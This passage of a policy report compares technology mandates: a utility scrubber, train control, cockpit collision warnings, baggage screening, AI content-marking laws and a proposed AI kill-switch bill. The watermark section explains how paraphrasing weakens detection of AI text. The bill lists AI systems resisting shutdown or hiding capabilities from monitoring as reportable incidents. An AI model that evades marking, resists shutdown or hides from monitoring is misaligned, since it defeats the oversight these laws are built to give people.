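None of this could change the ruling that the scrubber was a prudent investment. The commission had judged the 2009 decision to keep building, and the hindsight rule excludes what happened to the plant afterwards. The decline might have supported a new used-and-useful challenge, but the sale removed the scrubber from PSNH's rate base, so the commission had no return to reduce.

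The bonds made the outcome even more final. The state pledged to investors that neither it nor its agencies would reduce the charge until the company had repaid them, unless the state protected them in some other way. The commission can still audit the costs behind the bonds and order PSNH to credit customers for any it finds imprudent. But the audit again tests only prudence, so an auditor might find that an expense was badly managed but could not object that the plant had closed.

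There are good reasons for this finality. Because nobody can revoke the charge, investors accept a low interest rate, which benefits the customers who pay the charge. It would also be unfair to use evidence that nobody had at the time to take money back from a company that obeyed the law. But the hindsight rule protects the company's past decision, while under the mandate someone needed to keep checking whether the scrubber was still worth building. PSNH did not update its analysis in 2009, and the commission had no power to order a different course, so by the time the evidence was clear, all that was left to decide was who would pay.

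Environmental regulators were better able to respond because their authority covered how the plant operated and did not depend on whether an old decision had been reasonable. EPA could keep the wastewater out of the river in 2020 regardless of what PSNH had spent, and the state could order a new soot test in 2024, but neither could refund customers.

| Evidence | Who could act | When | What happened |
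|---|---|---|---|
| The scrubber removes too little mercury | The Department of Environmental Services, by approving a repair plan, or a variance if the owner asked | After any year's shortfall from July 2013 | Early tests showed 97 to 98 percent removal |
| The plant exceeds another air limit | The Department of Environmental Services | After a failed test | It ordered a retest in February 2024 |
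| Pollutants move into the water | EPA, through the discharge permit | Before any discharge and at each permit renewal | It objected in 2010 and authorized no discharge in 2020 |
| A better method exists | The legislature | At any time, but with most of the money unspent only until about early 2009 | It left the technology unchanged |
| Equipment stands idle | The commission, by denying a return | When it set rates, until the sale | It found everything used and useful in 2016 |
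| The plant is no longer worth running | The owner, by closing or selling it, or the legislature | Before construction to save the scrubber's cost, afterwards only to save running costs | PSNH sold it in 2018 and Granite Shore closed it in 2025 |

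## Mandates where a technical agency judges the technology

The New Hampshire commission could review what the scrubber cost but not whether a scrubber was the right device. Three federal safety mandates gave an expert agency the job of judging the technology. Congress ordered railroads to install automatic braking, airlines to carry collision warning systems and the government to screen checked bags for explosives. In each case an agency sets technical requirements, checks equipment against them and can revise them without a new law.

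### Positive train control

In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month Congress enacted the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required many passenger and freight railroads to install positive train control (PTC) by December 31, 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2015), the law defines PTC as a system that could prevent accidents by automatically stopping a train when a collision or derailment is imminent, and does not describe it in technical terms. This definition is closer to a performance standard than New Hampshire's order for a wet scrubber is.

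Signals and sensors along the track send the locomotive's computer the train's location, its speed limit and how far ahead it has permission to travel. If the train breaks one of those limits, the onboard equipment slows or stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) describes a fuller version, communications-based train control, which would let railroads fit more trains on a line and burn less fuel. The statute left the design open, but no U.S. railroad was installing this version because it cost more and would have made the deadline harder to meet.

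The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which had to write the detailed rules, did not think the safety benefits justified the cost. In its analysis for the 2010 rule, it estimated that the mandate would cost roughly $9.5 billion to $13 billion over twenty years and bring safety benefits worth less than $700 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, highlighted this finding in a 2013 report and noted that railroads might later gain business benefits as well. The FRA could not cancel the mandate on these grounds. It could judge whether a railroad's system worked, but Congress had already required railroads to have one, much as New Hampshire's legislature had required the scrubber.

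GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) found that commuter railroads do not have to report what they spend on operating and maintaining PTC separately from their other costs. A utility commission would have required them to report it separately.

Congress had some warning that the railroads would be late. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Positive train control implementation* (2012) was the progress report that the 2008 law required by the end of 2012, and GAO's 2013 report described the difficulty of meeting the deadline. Legislators introduced bills on the mandate, including one to give railroads federal money, but did not pass them. On October 29, 2015, two months before the deadline, a new law moved the deadline to the end of 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, a railroad that met six criteria could get up to two more years. By that point Congress had little choice,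 since enforcing the original date would have meant penalizing or stopping much of the country's rail traffic.

The delay contributed to a fatal derailment in December 2017. An Amtrak train entered a 30-mile-per-hour curve near DuPont, Washington, at about 78 miles per hour, on a line where PTC was not yet operating, and three people were killed.

A year before the final deadline, more than three-quarters of the 42 railroads under the mandate were running advanced tests or already had PTC working on their own track, but GAO reported that they still had work to do. Each railroad's system also had to work with the trains of other companies that used its track. In late December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles and that it had certified every host railroad's system. The railroads finished twelve years after the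 law passed and five years after its original deadline.

Certification shows that a system meets the technical requirements, which cover only some kinds of accident. METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020) lists four: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. PTC does not stop a car from driving onto a crossing or detect a failing wheel. It is also not designed to detect an overheated wheel bearing, the fault that led to a freight train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023.

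### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Engineers had been working on collision avoidance since two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. After an airliner hit a private plane over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress passed a 1987 law requiring the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then issued a rule covering passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats. Congress later moved the deadline from the end of 1991 to the end of 1993.

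TCAS II had already been tested on scheduled flights when legislators named it, although much of the airline experience came after they voted. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with its displays hidden from the pilots, while observers recorded its advisories. In 1987 Piedmont flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours and let pilots act on the advisories. The FAA's introduction to the system describes these trials and later ones at United and Northwest.

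The system sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance and altitude. It measures danger mainly in time, using a quantity called tau:

tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots.

Above 20,000 feet, a crew gets a traffic advisory, a prompt to look for the other aircraft, when tau falls below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Two airliners closing at 720 knots would be 9.6 nautical miles apart at the first alert and 7 at the second. Both alerts also require the aircraft to be close in altitude or converging vertically. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, their computers coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. The system is designed on the assumption that each pilot will start the maneuver within five seconds.

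Safety studies cited by the FAA estimated that TCAS would cut near-collisions by more than 90 percent. They also found that it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. Experience in service led to two early revisions. Version 6.04a, in 1993, cut false alarms at low altitude. Version 7.0, in 1997, reduced the number of advisories and how far pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, which had been causing trouble for air traffic controllers.

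### The collision at Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them whether to climb or descend. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

A Swiss controller, working alone and moving between two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out the "climb" instruction, but the commander followed the controller. The DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions.

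Version 7.0 could reverse its advice if the other aircraft did something unexpected. Reversing its advice to tell the DHL crew to climb might have separated the two planes. But the software had a weakness when two aircraft at nearly the same height moved in the same vertical direction and only one pilot obeyed the system. A near-collision in Japan in 2001 had involved the same kind of encounter.

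The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, put much of the blame on the rules for using TCAS. The Russian operator's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the DHL crew's manual told them to follow TCAS. The BFU's report also quotes inconsistent international guidance, with one passage warning that maneuvers against an advisory must be avoided and another leaving pilots free to use their "best judgement". A certified device can work as designed and still fail to prevent a crash if its users have conflicting instructions.

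The standard for version 7.1, approved in June 2008, added logic to recognize this kind of vertical chase and reverse the advice. Routine monitoring had also shown that some pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" climbed or descended faster when they should have slowed, so the new version said "level off" instead. Rosenkrans (2011), in *Appreciating Value*, dates its introduction to 2010, when it began to spread through about 25,000 TCAS units worldwide.

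The revision came six years after the crash, and the FAA then let airlines keep older versions for the "foreseeable future" where it had authorized them. Some could still use the 1993 version, which could not start a reversal between two TCAS-equipped aircraft. The European Union, by contrast, required existing aircraft to have version 7.1 by December 2015, more than thirteen years after Überlingen.

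### The Washington collision and ADS-B In

Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS II issues no instructions to maneuver, because an order to dive would be dangerous so close to the ground. The crew gets only a traffic advisory, 20 seconds before the predicted closest approach. On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, and 67 people died. The jet's collision warning system worked properly but gave no instruction because of this limit, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026).

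A different technology might have warned the pilots sooner. In Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), equipment called ADS-B Out transmits an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives these signals and shows pilots nearby traffic. The FAA already required ADS-B Out in busy airspace, but it did not require ADS-B In. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot write regulations, calculated that an ADS-B alert could have come 59 seconds before the collision. The crew had 19 seconds of warning, according to the pilots' union leader quoted in AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. Another 40 seconds would have given the pilots a much better chance of avoiding the collision, although they would still have had to find the helicopter at night and decide what to do.

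The NTSB had recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, but the FAA had not done so, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. This is a good argument for legislators naming a technology themselves, because the FAA had the expertise and authority to act but did not have to adopt the recommendation.

Congress then disagreed over how specific the mandate should be. The Senate's ROTOR Act, passed unanimously in December 2025, would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out. The FAA would still set performance standards for the alerts. The bill failed in the House in February 2026, where the vote of 264 to 133 was one short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support. Representative Sam Graves, who chairs the House transportation committee, objected to a mandate that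 "limits the aviation community to one technology", according to AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act*.

The House's own bill, the ALERT Act, was broader. It would have the FAA set rules and performance standards, including for newer collision avoidance systems to succeed TCAS II (AVweb, *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week*). It would also let some aircraft comply with portable receivers (AVweb, *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*). The NTSB opposed an early version but accepted the amended bill. The pilots' union still insisted on a full ADS-B In requirement for airliners.

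On November 17, 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is already mandatory. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. The military rules matter because the Army helicopter was flying without ADS-B Out on the night of the collision, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. In early December those rules were still unsettled and Congress had not passed a final bill, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

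### Explosives detection for checked baggage

Two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and ordered it to screen all checked baggage for explosives. The Aviation and Transportation Security Act set a deadline of the end of 2002, which Congress later extended to the end of 2003.

TSA used two kinds of machine. An explosives detection system scans a bag with X-rays, like a hospital CT scanner, and sounds an alarm if an object has the physical properties of an explosive. A trace detector analyzes residue that a screener has wiped off the bag. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005), to move quickly, TSA put minivan-sized machines in airport lobbies without connecting them to the conveyor belts, so staff had to load and unload them by hand. When bags piled up, TSA allowed alternative procedures, which GAO found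 involved trade-offs in how well screeners could detect explosives.

TSA had far more control over this technology than New Hampshire's commission had over the scrubber. Federal law requires it to periodically review which explosives threaten aircraft, how much of each could cause catastrophic damage, and what existing technology can detect. TSA sets the detection standard with advice from outside experts and certifies machines based on tests at a government laboratory. It also buys and deploys the equipment. By 2011, it had made more than $8 billion available for checked-baggage screening since fiscal year 2001.

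TSA used its power to raise the standard, but the machines in airports did not keep up. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2011) found that in January 2011 some machines were operating at the 2005 standard and the rest at the FAA's 1998 standard. None met the newest standard, from January 2010. TSA had only started deploying machines that met the 2005 standard in 2009.

Some of the older machines needed new hardware. Others already had the better detection software, but TSA had not switched it on. Officials first wanted to test whether the new settings would produce more false alarms and so require more staff. They put off that test because they expected a computer-modeling project to lead to another change in the standard. The project began in 2007 and was still unfinished in April 2011. Meanwhile, TSA left machines running at a level it had itself judged inadequate.

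To meet the 2010 standard, manufacturers needed data on the explosives that their software had to recognize, but some were so unstable that government laboratories struggled to handle them safely. TSA started buying machines while it was still collecting the data, which helped delay the purchase by more than seven months. It planned to spend $256 million on the first 260 machines. GAO also warned that the trace detectors, which screeners use to check an alarm, might not recognize every explosive that the new scanners could find.

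A GAO report quoted by Security Magazine later found that TSA did not make sure screening machines continued to meet detection requirements after deployment, even though their performance can degrade over time. In 2015 and 2016, government tests of a sample of trace detectors and bottle scanners found that some no longer met the requirements. TSA's parent department accepted GAO's five recommendations on screening technology, according to HSToday.

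### What technical authority changed

| | Positive train control | TCAS II | Baggage screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 | Public Law 100-223 of 1987 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001 |
| Original deadline | End of 2015 | End of 1991 | End of 2002 |
| Final deadline | End of 2018, or 2020 for railroads that qualified | End of 1993 | End of 2003 |
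| Agency's technical power | FRA certifies each railroad's system | FAA approves equipment and sets rules for its use | TSA sets the detection standard and certifies machines |
| Who paid | Freight and commuter railroads, some with public money | Aircraft operators | Mostly the federal government |
| Later evidence | Costs exceeded the expected safety benefits | The software could fail to reverse its advice | Machines ran at outdated standards |
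| Response | Congress kept the mandate and moved the date | Standards bodies and regulators approved version 7.1 | TSA planned upgrades after GAO's audit |

The main advantage of giving an agency technical authority was that it could change the requirement after the law passed. The 1987 law named TCAS II, but Congress did not have to approve each new version of the software. TSA could likewise add explosives to its list. At Merrimack, switching to a different device would have required a new statute.

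Cost review would also have missed most of what went wrong in these cases. An auditor could have confirmed that TSA paid a fair price for a certified scanner without learning that its better software was switched off. A scanner set to the 1998 standard would pass a loose used-and-useful test like Michigan's because it was in service.

A new standard does little until someone upgrades the equipment to meet it. TSA took four years to begin deploying machines that met its 2005 standard, and the aviation authorities took six years after Überlingen just to approve the new TCAS software. Some of that time went into testing, which is necessary for a device that tells pilots to change course. Funding and staffing problems also slowed the upgrades, and neither TSA nor the aviation authorities had set a deadline for replacing or upgrading every old unit in the United States.

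All three programs missed their original dates, while PSNH finished its scrubber nearly two years early. Much of the difference comes from the size of the projects rather than from cost-only review. PSNH was installing familiar equipment at a single plant, while the railroads had to make dozens of systems work together. PSNH also had a legal right to recover its prudent costs and earned credits for early mercury cuts. Neither the railroads nor the airlines had a commission that would guarantee they could recover their costs, and such a guarantee probably helps a company move faster.

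Three well-known programs are not enough to establish how often statutory deadlines are missed, or how much of any delay comes from technical review. Congress acted after a disaster in each case, so it may have set unusually ambitious deadlines. These programs are also well documented because the accident investigators and GAO were independent of the agencies running them. Problems with a less prominent mandate might go unnoticed, even if the same kind of agency ran it.

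Some of these technologies are also easier to change than others. An airline can load new software into many TCAS units, and TSA can replace scanners one airport at a time. A scrubber is a single large structure, so a technical agency in New Hampshire could have done the most good before about 2009, while most of the money was still unspent.

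## Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked

The clearest examples of laws that name an AI technique are those requiring companies to mark the images, sound and text their systems produce. The European Union, California and China all have such laws in force. They resemble only the first part of the New Hampshire arrangement, because none of them entitles companies to recover the cost from customers or limits the enforcer to reviewing costs. But they show how lawmakers specify a technique that engineers are still developing, and who can change the requirement if it works badly.

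### How the marks work

The simplest mark is a label that people can see or hear, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of an image or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. People don't need special software to understand it, but they can remove it by cropping the image or trimming the recording.

A second method uses metadata, the information a file carries alongside its content. The AI system records in the metadata that it made the image and adds a digital signature, so software can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to TechInformed, the standard reveals tampering but cannot stop someone from removing the metadata, and a file with its metadata removed looks the same as one that never had any.

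An invisible watermark is part of the content itself, such as slight changes to an image's pixels that only a detector can pick up. If an image loses its C2PA record, the more durable version of C2PA uses a watermark or a stored fingerprint of the image to find a copy.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so its watermark has to be in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a widely studied method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and scores every candidate for the next one. The watermark changes this process slightly:

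1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary, in effect at random, into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. It raises the scores of the green tokens a little, and the model then picks a token as usual.
3. It makes new lists for the next token and repeats the process.

A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens, G of them are green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the detection score is

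z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text contains 130 green tokens. Chance would produce about 100, give or take 7.1, so the score is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 texts without a watermark would score that high.

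The score rises with the square root of the text's length. It falls when someone rewrites the text, because only about half of the new words are green. The table is based on the assumptions that 65 percent of the tokens in the original are green and that a paraphrase replaces half of the tokens.

| Length of text | Average score, original | Average score, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2.1 | 1.1 |
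| 200 tokens | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 800 tokens | 8.5 | 4.2 |

A detector that flags scores above 4 would usually miss the paraphrased 200-token text. Lowering the threshold to 2.1 would catch about half of such texts but also flag about 17 of every 1,000 human-written texts. A school that checked 10,000 honest essays at that threshold would accuse about 170 students. The method also works poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation.

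### What tests have found

In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive paraphrasing. After people thoroughly rewrote watermarked text, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, which is close to what the simple calculation above predicts. A watermark can therefore survive rewriting in a long article, but probably not in a short post.

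*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a staff analysis for legislators from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called image watermarking a technology "in its infancy". It warned that screenshots, compression and editing can remove marks, and that people can get a mark added to a genuine picture to make it look fake. The analysis gives no test results and does not distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones, so it is better evidence of what legislators knew than of how often marks fail.

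Companies' own test results are hard to compare. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's guide to complying with its marking rule, acknowledges that the field still lacks recognized benchmarks. Until some emerge, each company may test its marks against its own benchmarks.

Marks also help only if companies add them and websites show them. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) found that only a minority of 50 widely used image generators marked their output adequately. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying C2PA data to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. Both tests took place before the European and Californian duties began, when marking was mostly voluntary in those places.

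By the end of July 2026, about 190 organizations had signed the EU code, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission lists 95 signatories to the part for companies that provide AI systems, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The image company Midjourney and xAI, which makes Grok, were not on the list but must still obey the law. Signing the code doesn't show that a company's marks work.

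### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act sets a performance standard. It requires providers of generative AI to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Providers do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August, according to the law firm Cobalt.

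The voluntary code requires signatories to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for as long as no single method meets all four of the Article's requirements. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text of 200 tokens or fewer needs neither. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that text watermarks may be less reliable. They let companies restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, who are less likely to misread a weak result.

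The code does not name a metadata standard. But IPTC (2026), a news-industry body that develops such standards, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria, which would leave companies with one choice.

A signatory may use a different technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well. This resembles the equivalency clause that Coglianese and colleagues described; New Hampshire's scrubber law had no such clause. Proving equal performance could be difficult, though. The code requires companies to test marks against deliberate attacks and against ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. It calls for "low error rates" but sets no maximum, so a company with a new method does not know in advance what result will satisfy the authorities.

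Each country's market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with EU rules, enforces the duty. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign the code must show that its own measures are adequate. Different national authorities will assess those measures individually, so they could reach different conclusions about the same watermark. The Commission has also issued non-binding guidelines meant to shape enforcement, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

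The drafters changed some technical requirements within months. In March 2026, the second draft required a watermark that the public could read. The final version in June made this watermark one of several options for letting people check content without trying every company's detector in turn (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Companies have until February 2, 2027, to adopt one of these options.

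### California

The California Legislature's first marking law, SB 942 (*California AI Transparency Act*, 2024), covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It required their providers to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not in text. Providers also had to offer a free detection tool and give users the option of a visible label. The legislature's second law, AB 853 (*California AI Transparency Act*, 2025), postponed these duties from January 2026 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large platforms and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

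SB 942 was already out of date when it took effect. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote it, told the Assembly committee that the leading methods of recording where content came from were "not accurately described by the law". His new bill, SB 1000, became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately. In the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), the legislature finds that laws on this subject need to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic".

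SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold and the visible-label option, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It kept the hidden mark, which must identify the provider, the AI system and the time of creation. The mark must also work with widely recognized industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", all to the extent technically feasible. These conditions are hard to meet together because C2PA metadata follows a recognized standard but can be removed. A company that relies on metadata alone would probably have to argue that adding a durable watermark was not feasible.

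The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels enforce the law by suing. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. No agency approves marking methods in advance. A company can choose any technique that meets the criteria, but it might not find out whether a court agrees that its technique meets them until someone sues.

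Another law signed the same day could matter more for the choice of technique. From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data (information about a file's origin and editing history) and show users what they find. But according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), which reproduces the law's text, platforms may ignore marks that are not compatible with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. This is reasonable, because platforms cannot be expected to read every company's private format. However, a better watermark would do little for ordinary users until a standards body adopted it, so private standards committees have much of the power over marking techniques that EPA has over pollution controls.

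### China

China's rules are the most specific. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025, together with a mandatory national standard. The Measures require both visible labels and hidden metadata, and they define the content broadly as any information generated or synthesized with AI. The standard sets details such as the size of the visible label and how to embed the metadata in different file types, according to ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. Companies therefore have little room to substitute another method.

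The rules also apply to the app stores and platforms that distribute AI products and content. People who post AI content must declare it and use the platform's labeling tools, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025). If a platform finds no hidden mark but a user reports the content as AI-generated, the platform should label it as possibly AI-generated. If no user reports it but other evidence points to AI, the label should say "suspected", as Inside Privacy explains. People can therefore get a warning even when the required technique has failed, though some of these warnings will appear on genuine content.

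Four government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Measures. In April 2026 the regulator acted against the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for failing to label content properly, TechNode (2026) reported. Its actions included inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problem, and the authorities also penalized the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

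Xiong reports in *The Label Mandate*, a personal newsletter, that Zhejiang province alone intercepted more than 25 million items that broke the rules. If the figure is right, it shows a large enforcement effort, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many unmarked items got through.

### Whether to require marks at all

California had earlier debated mandatory marking over AB 3211, a 2024 bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that would have required watermarks designed to be very hard to remove. OpenAI supported the bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that it required more than the technology could do. The bill did not pass the state Senate, and Wicks later wrote AB 853 and AB 2713.

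The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objects more broadly to labeling mandates. It argues that people who intend to deceive will avoid or remove the marks, so lawmakers should instead address harms such as fraud, regardless of the tools people use to commit them.

Supporters reply that a mark can be useful even if it doesn't prevent all deception. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Senator Josh Becker's office acknowledges that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation, but describes it as another tool for voters and journalists.

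When only some AI-generated images are marked, the absence of a mark is useful evidence that an image is real, but far from proof. Suppose half of the images on a website come from AI, 60 percent of those carry a readable mark, and no genuine image does. Out of 100 images, 30 are marked, which leaves 20 unmarked AI images and 50 genuine ones. A visitor who sees no mark can lower the chance that an image is AI-generated from 50 percent to about 29 percent. But the people who make the images most likely to do harm also have the most reason to avoid marks, so unmarked political images or payment requests could be much more likely than that to be AI-generated.

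Becker made a similar argument against visible labels, saying they imply that everything without a label is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, opposed dropping the visible option because visible marks are the easiest for consumers to use. Both arguments have merit, but hidden marks do not remove the false reassurance. From January, platforms must show people what the marks contain, and some viewers will take an empty result as proof that the content is genuine.

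Marks can also harm people who are not deceiving anyone. Disability Rights California pointed out that some people with conditions such as ALS speak through AI voice tools. A mark could label their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. In response, the legislature exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology. The exemption lasts until 2029, and companies that falsely claim it face a $50,000 penalty.

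### If the technique proved inadequate

Each jurisdiction has someone who could act if researchers showed that ordinary editing removed most of the marks these laws require, but their powers differ.

| | Who would hear the evidence | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office | The authorities could reject a company's method, and the AI Office could update the code |
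| California | A judge, if a public lawyer sued, or the legislature | The judge could decide only whether a company had complied, while the legislature could rewrite the duty |
| China | The regulators that issued and enforce the Measures | They could revise the rules and seek changes to the standard |

The EU has the clearest process for considering technical evidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires signatories to test their marks regularly and follow up on well-founded reports of shortcomings, including reports from outsiders. It also provides for the AI Office to review the code at least every two years, whereas EPA normally has eight years to review its standards for new industrial plants. Since Article 50 names no particular method, the drafters could replace watermarks in the code without new legislation.

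The European and Californian laws both use the phrase "technically feasible", so evidence that a technique is weak can reduce what companies owe the public. If researchers proved that no watermark survives paraphrasing, for example, a company could argue that the law no longer required it to provide one that did. Evidence of a better technique can add to companies' obligations, most clearly in the EU, where Article 50 requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

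California depends more on its legislature, which corrected the law within two months of when it took effect. New Hampshire's legislators left the scrubber requirement unchanged in 2009, even though its estimated cost had nearly doubled. But the politics were much easier in California. The state Senate had passed SB 1000 by 33 votes to 1, no group registered opposition with the Assembly committee, and the industry association TechNet wanted the original law fixed before it took effect. In New Hampshire, the company building the scrubber wanted to keep the mandate and had already spent much of the money. SB 1000 shows that legislators can act quickly when companies want a change, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so if research showed that a more expensive technique was needed.

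SB 1000 also blocked pending lawsuits over conduct that the new version allows. Companies benefited from what legislators had learned since 2024, much as the hindsight rule protects a utility from being judged on what regulators learn later.

In China the same officials write and enforce the rules, so they could act without waiting for a court or a legislature, but they would also be judging their own choice of technique. Some of the best evidence may stay inside companies. For example, Xiong reports that the video app Douyin has internal teams compete to evade and improve its detection of AI content.

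No regulator can easily repair content already in circulation, because a new watermark protects only what companies generate after they adopt it. Older images keep their old marks, so the EU code requires a replacement detector to recognize those too. If a company stops offering a detector it developed and provides no replacement, for example because the company is closing, it must give the detector to the authorities.

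## Bills that would require AI shutdown capability or chip location checks

Two bills before the U.S. Congress would add technical requirements for AI beyond content marking. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the largest AI companies keep the ability to turn their systems off. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up in countries such as China. Neither had become law by early December 2026, although the chip bill was close to passing.

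In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the means to shut it down completely, along with any copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

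### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at U.S. cloud prices. If renting one chip costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys the use of 10,000 chips for about five and a half months. A system is covered only if the company also offers it to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

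The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop inference (running a model to produce output), cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors also promise an ability to throttle systems and a graduated response that matches the severity of an incident. Under the bill, DHS would only have to consider requiring those milder steps, which include slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

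Companies would have to report four kinds of incident:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

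If DHS determines that one of these has happened, it may order the company to act after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The order must be proportionate and can go as far as a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

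| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| DHS issues rules requiring the shutdown capability | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
| DHS publishes voluntary standards for shutting systems down | 180 days after enactment |
| A company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| A company asks DHS to reconsider an emergency order | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS answers the company | 5 days after the request, which fails if DHS does not answer |
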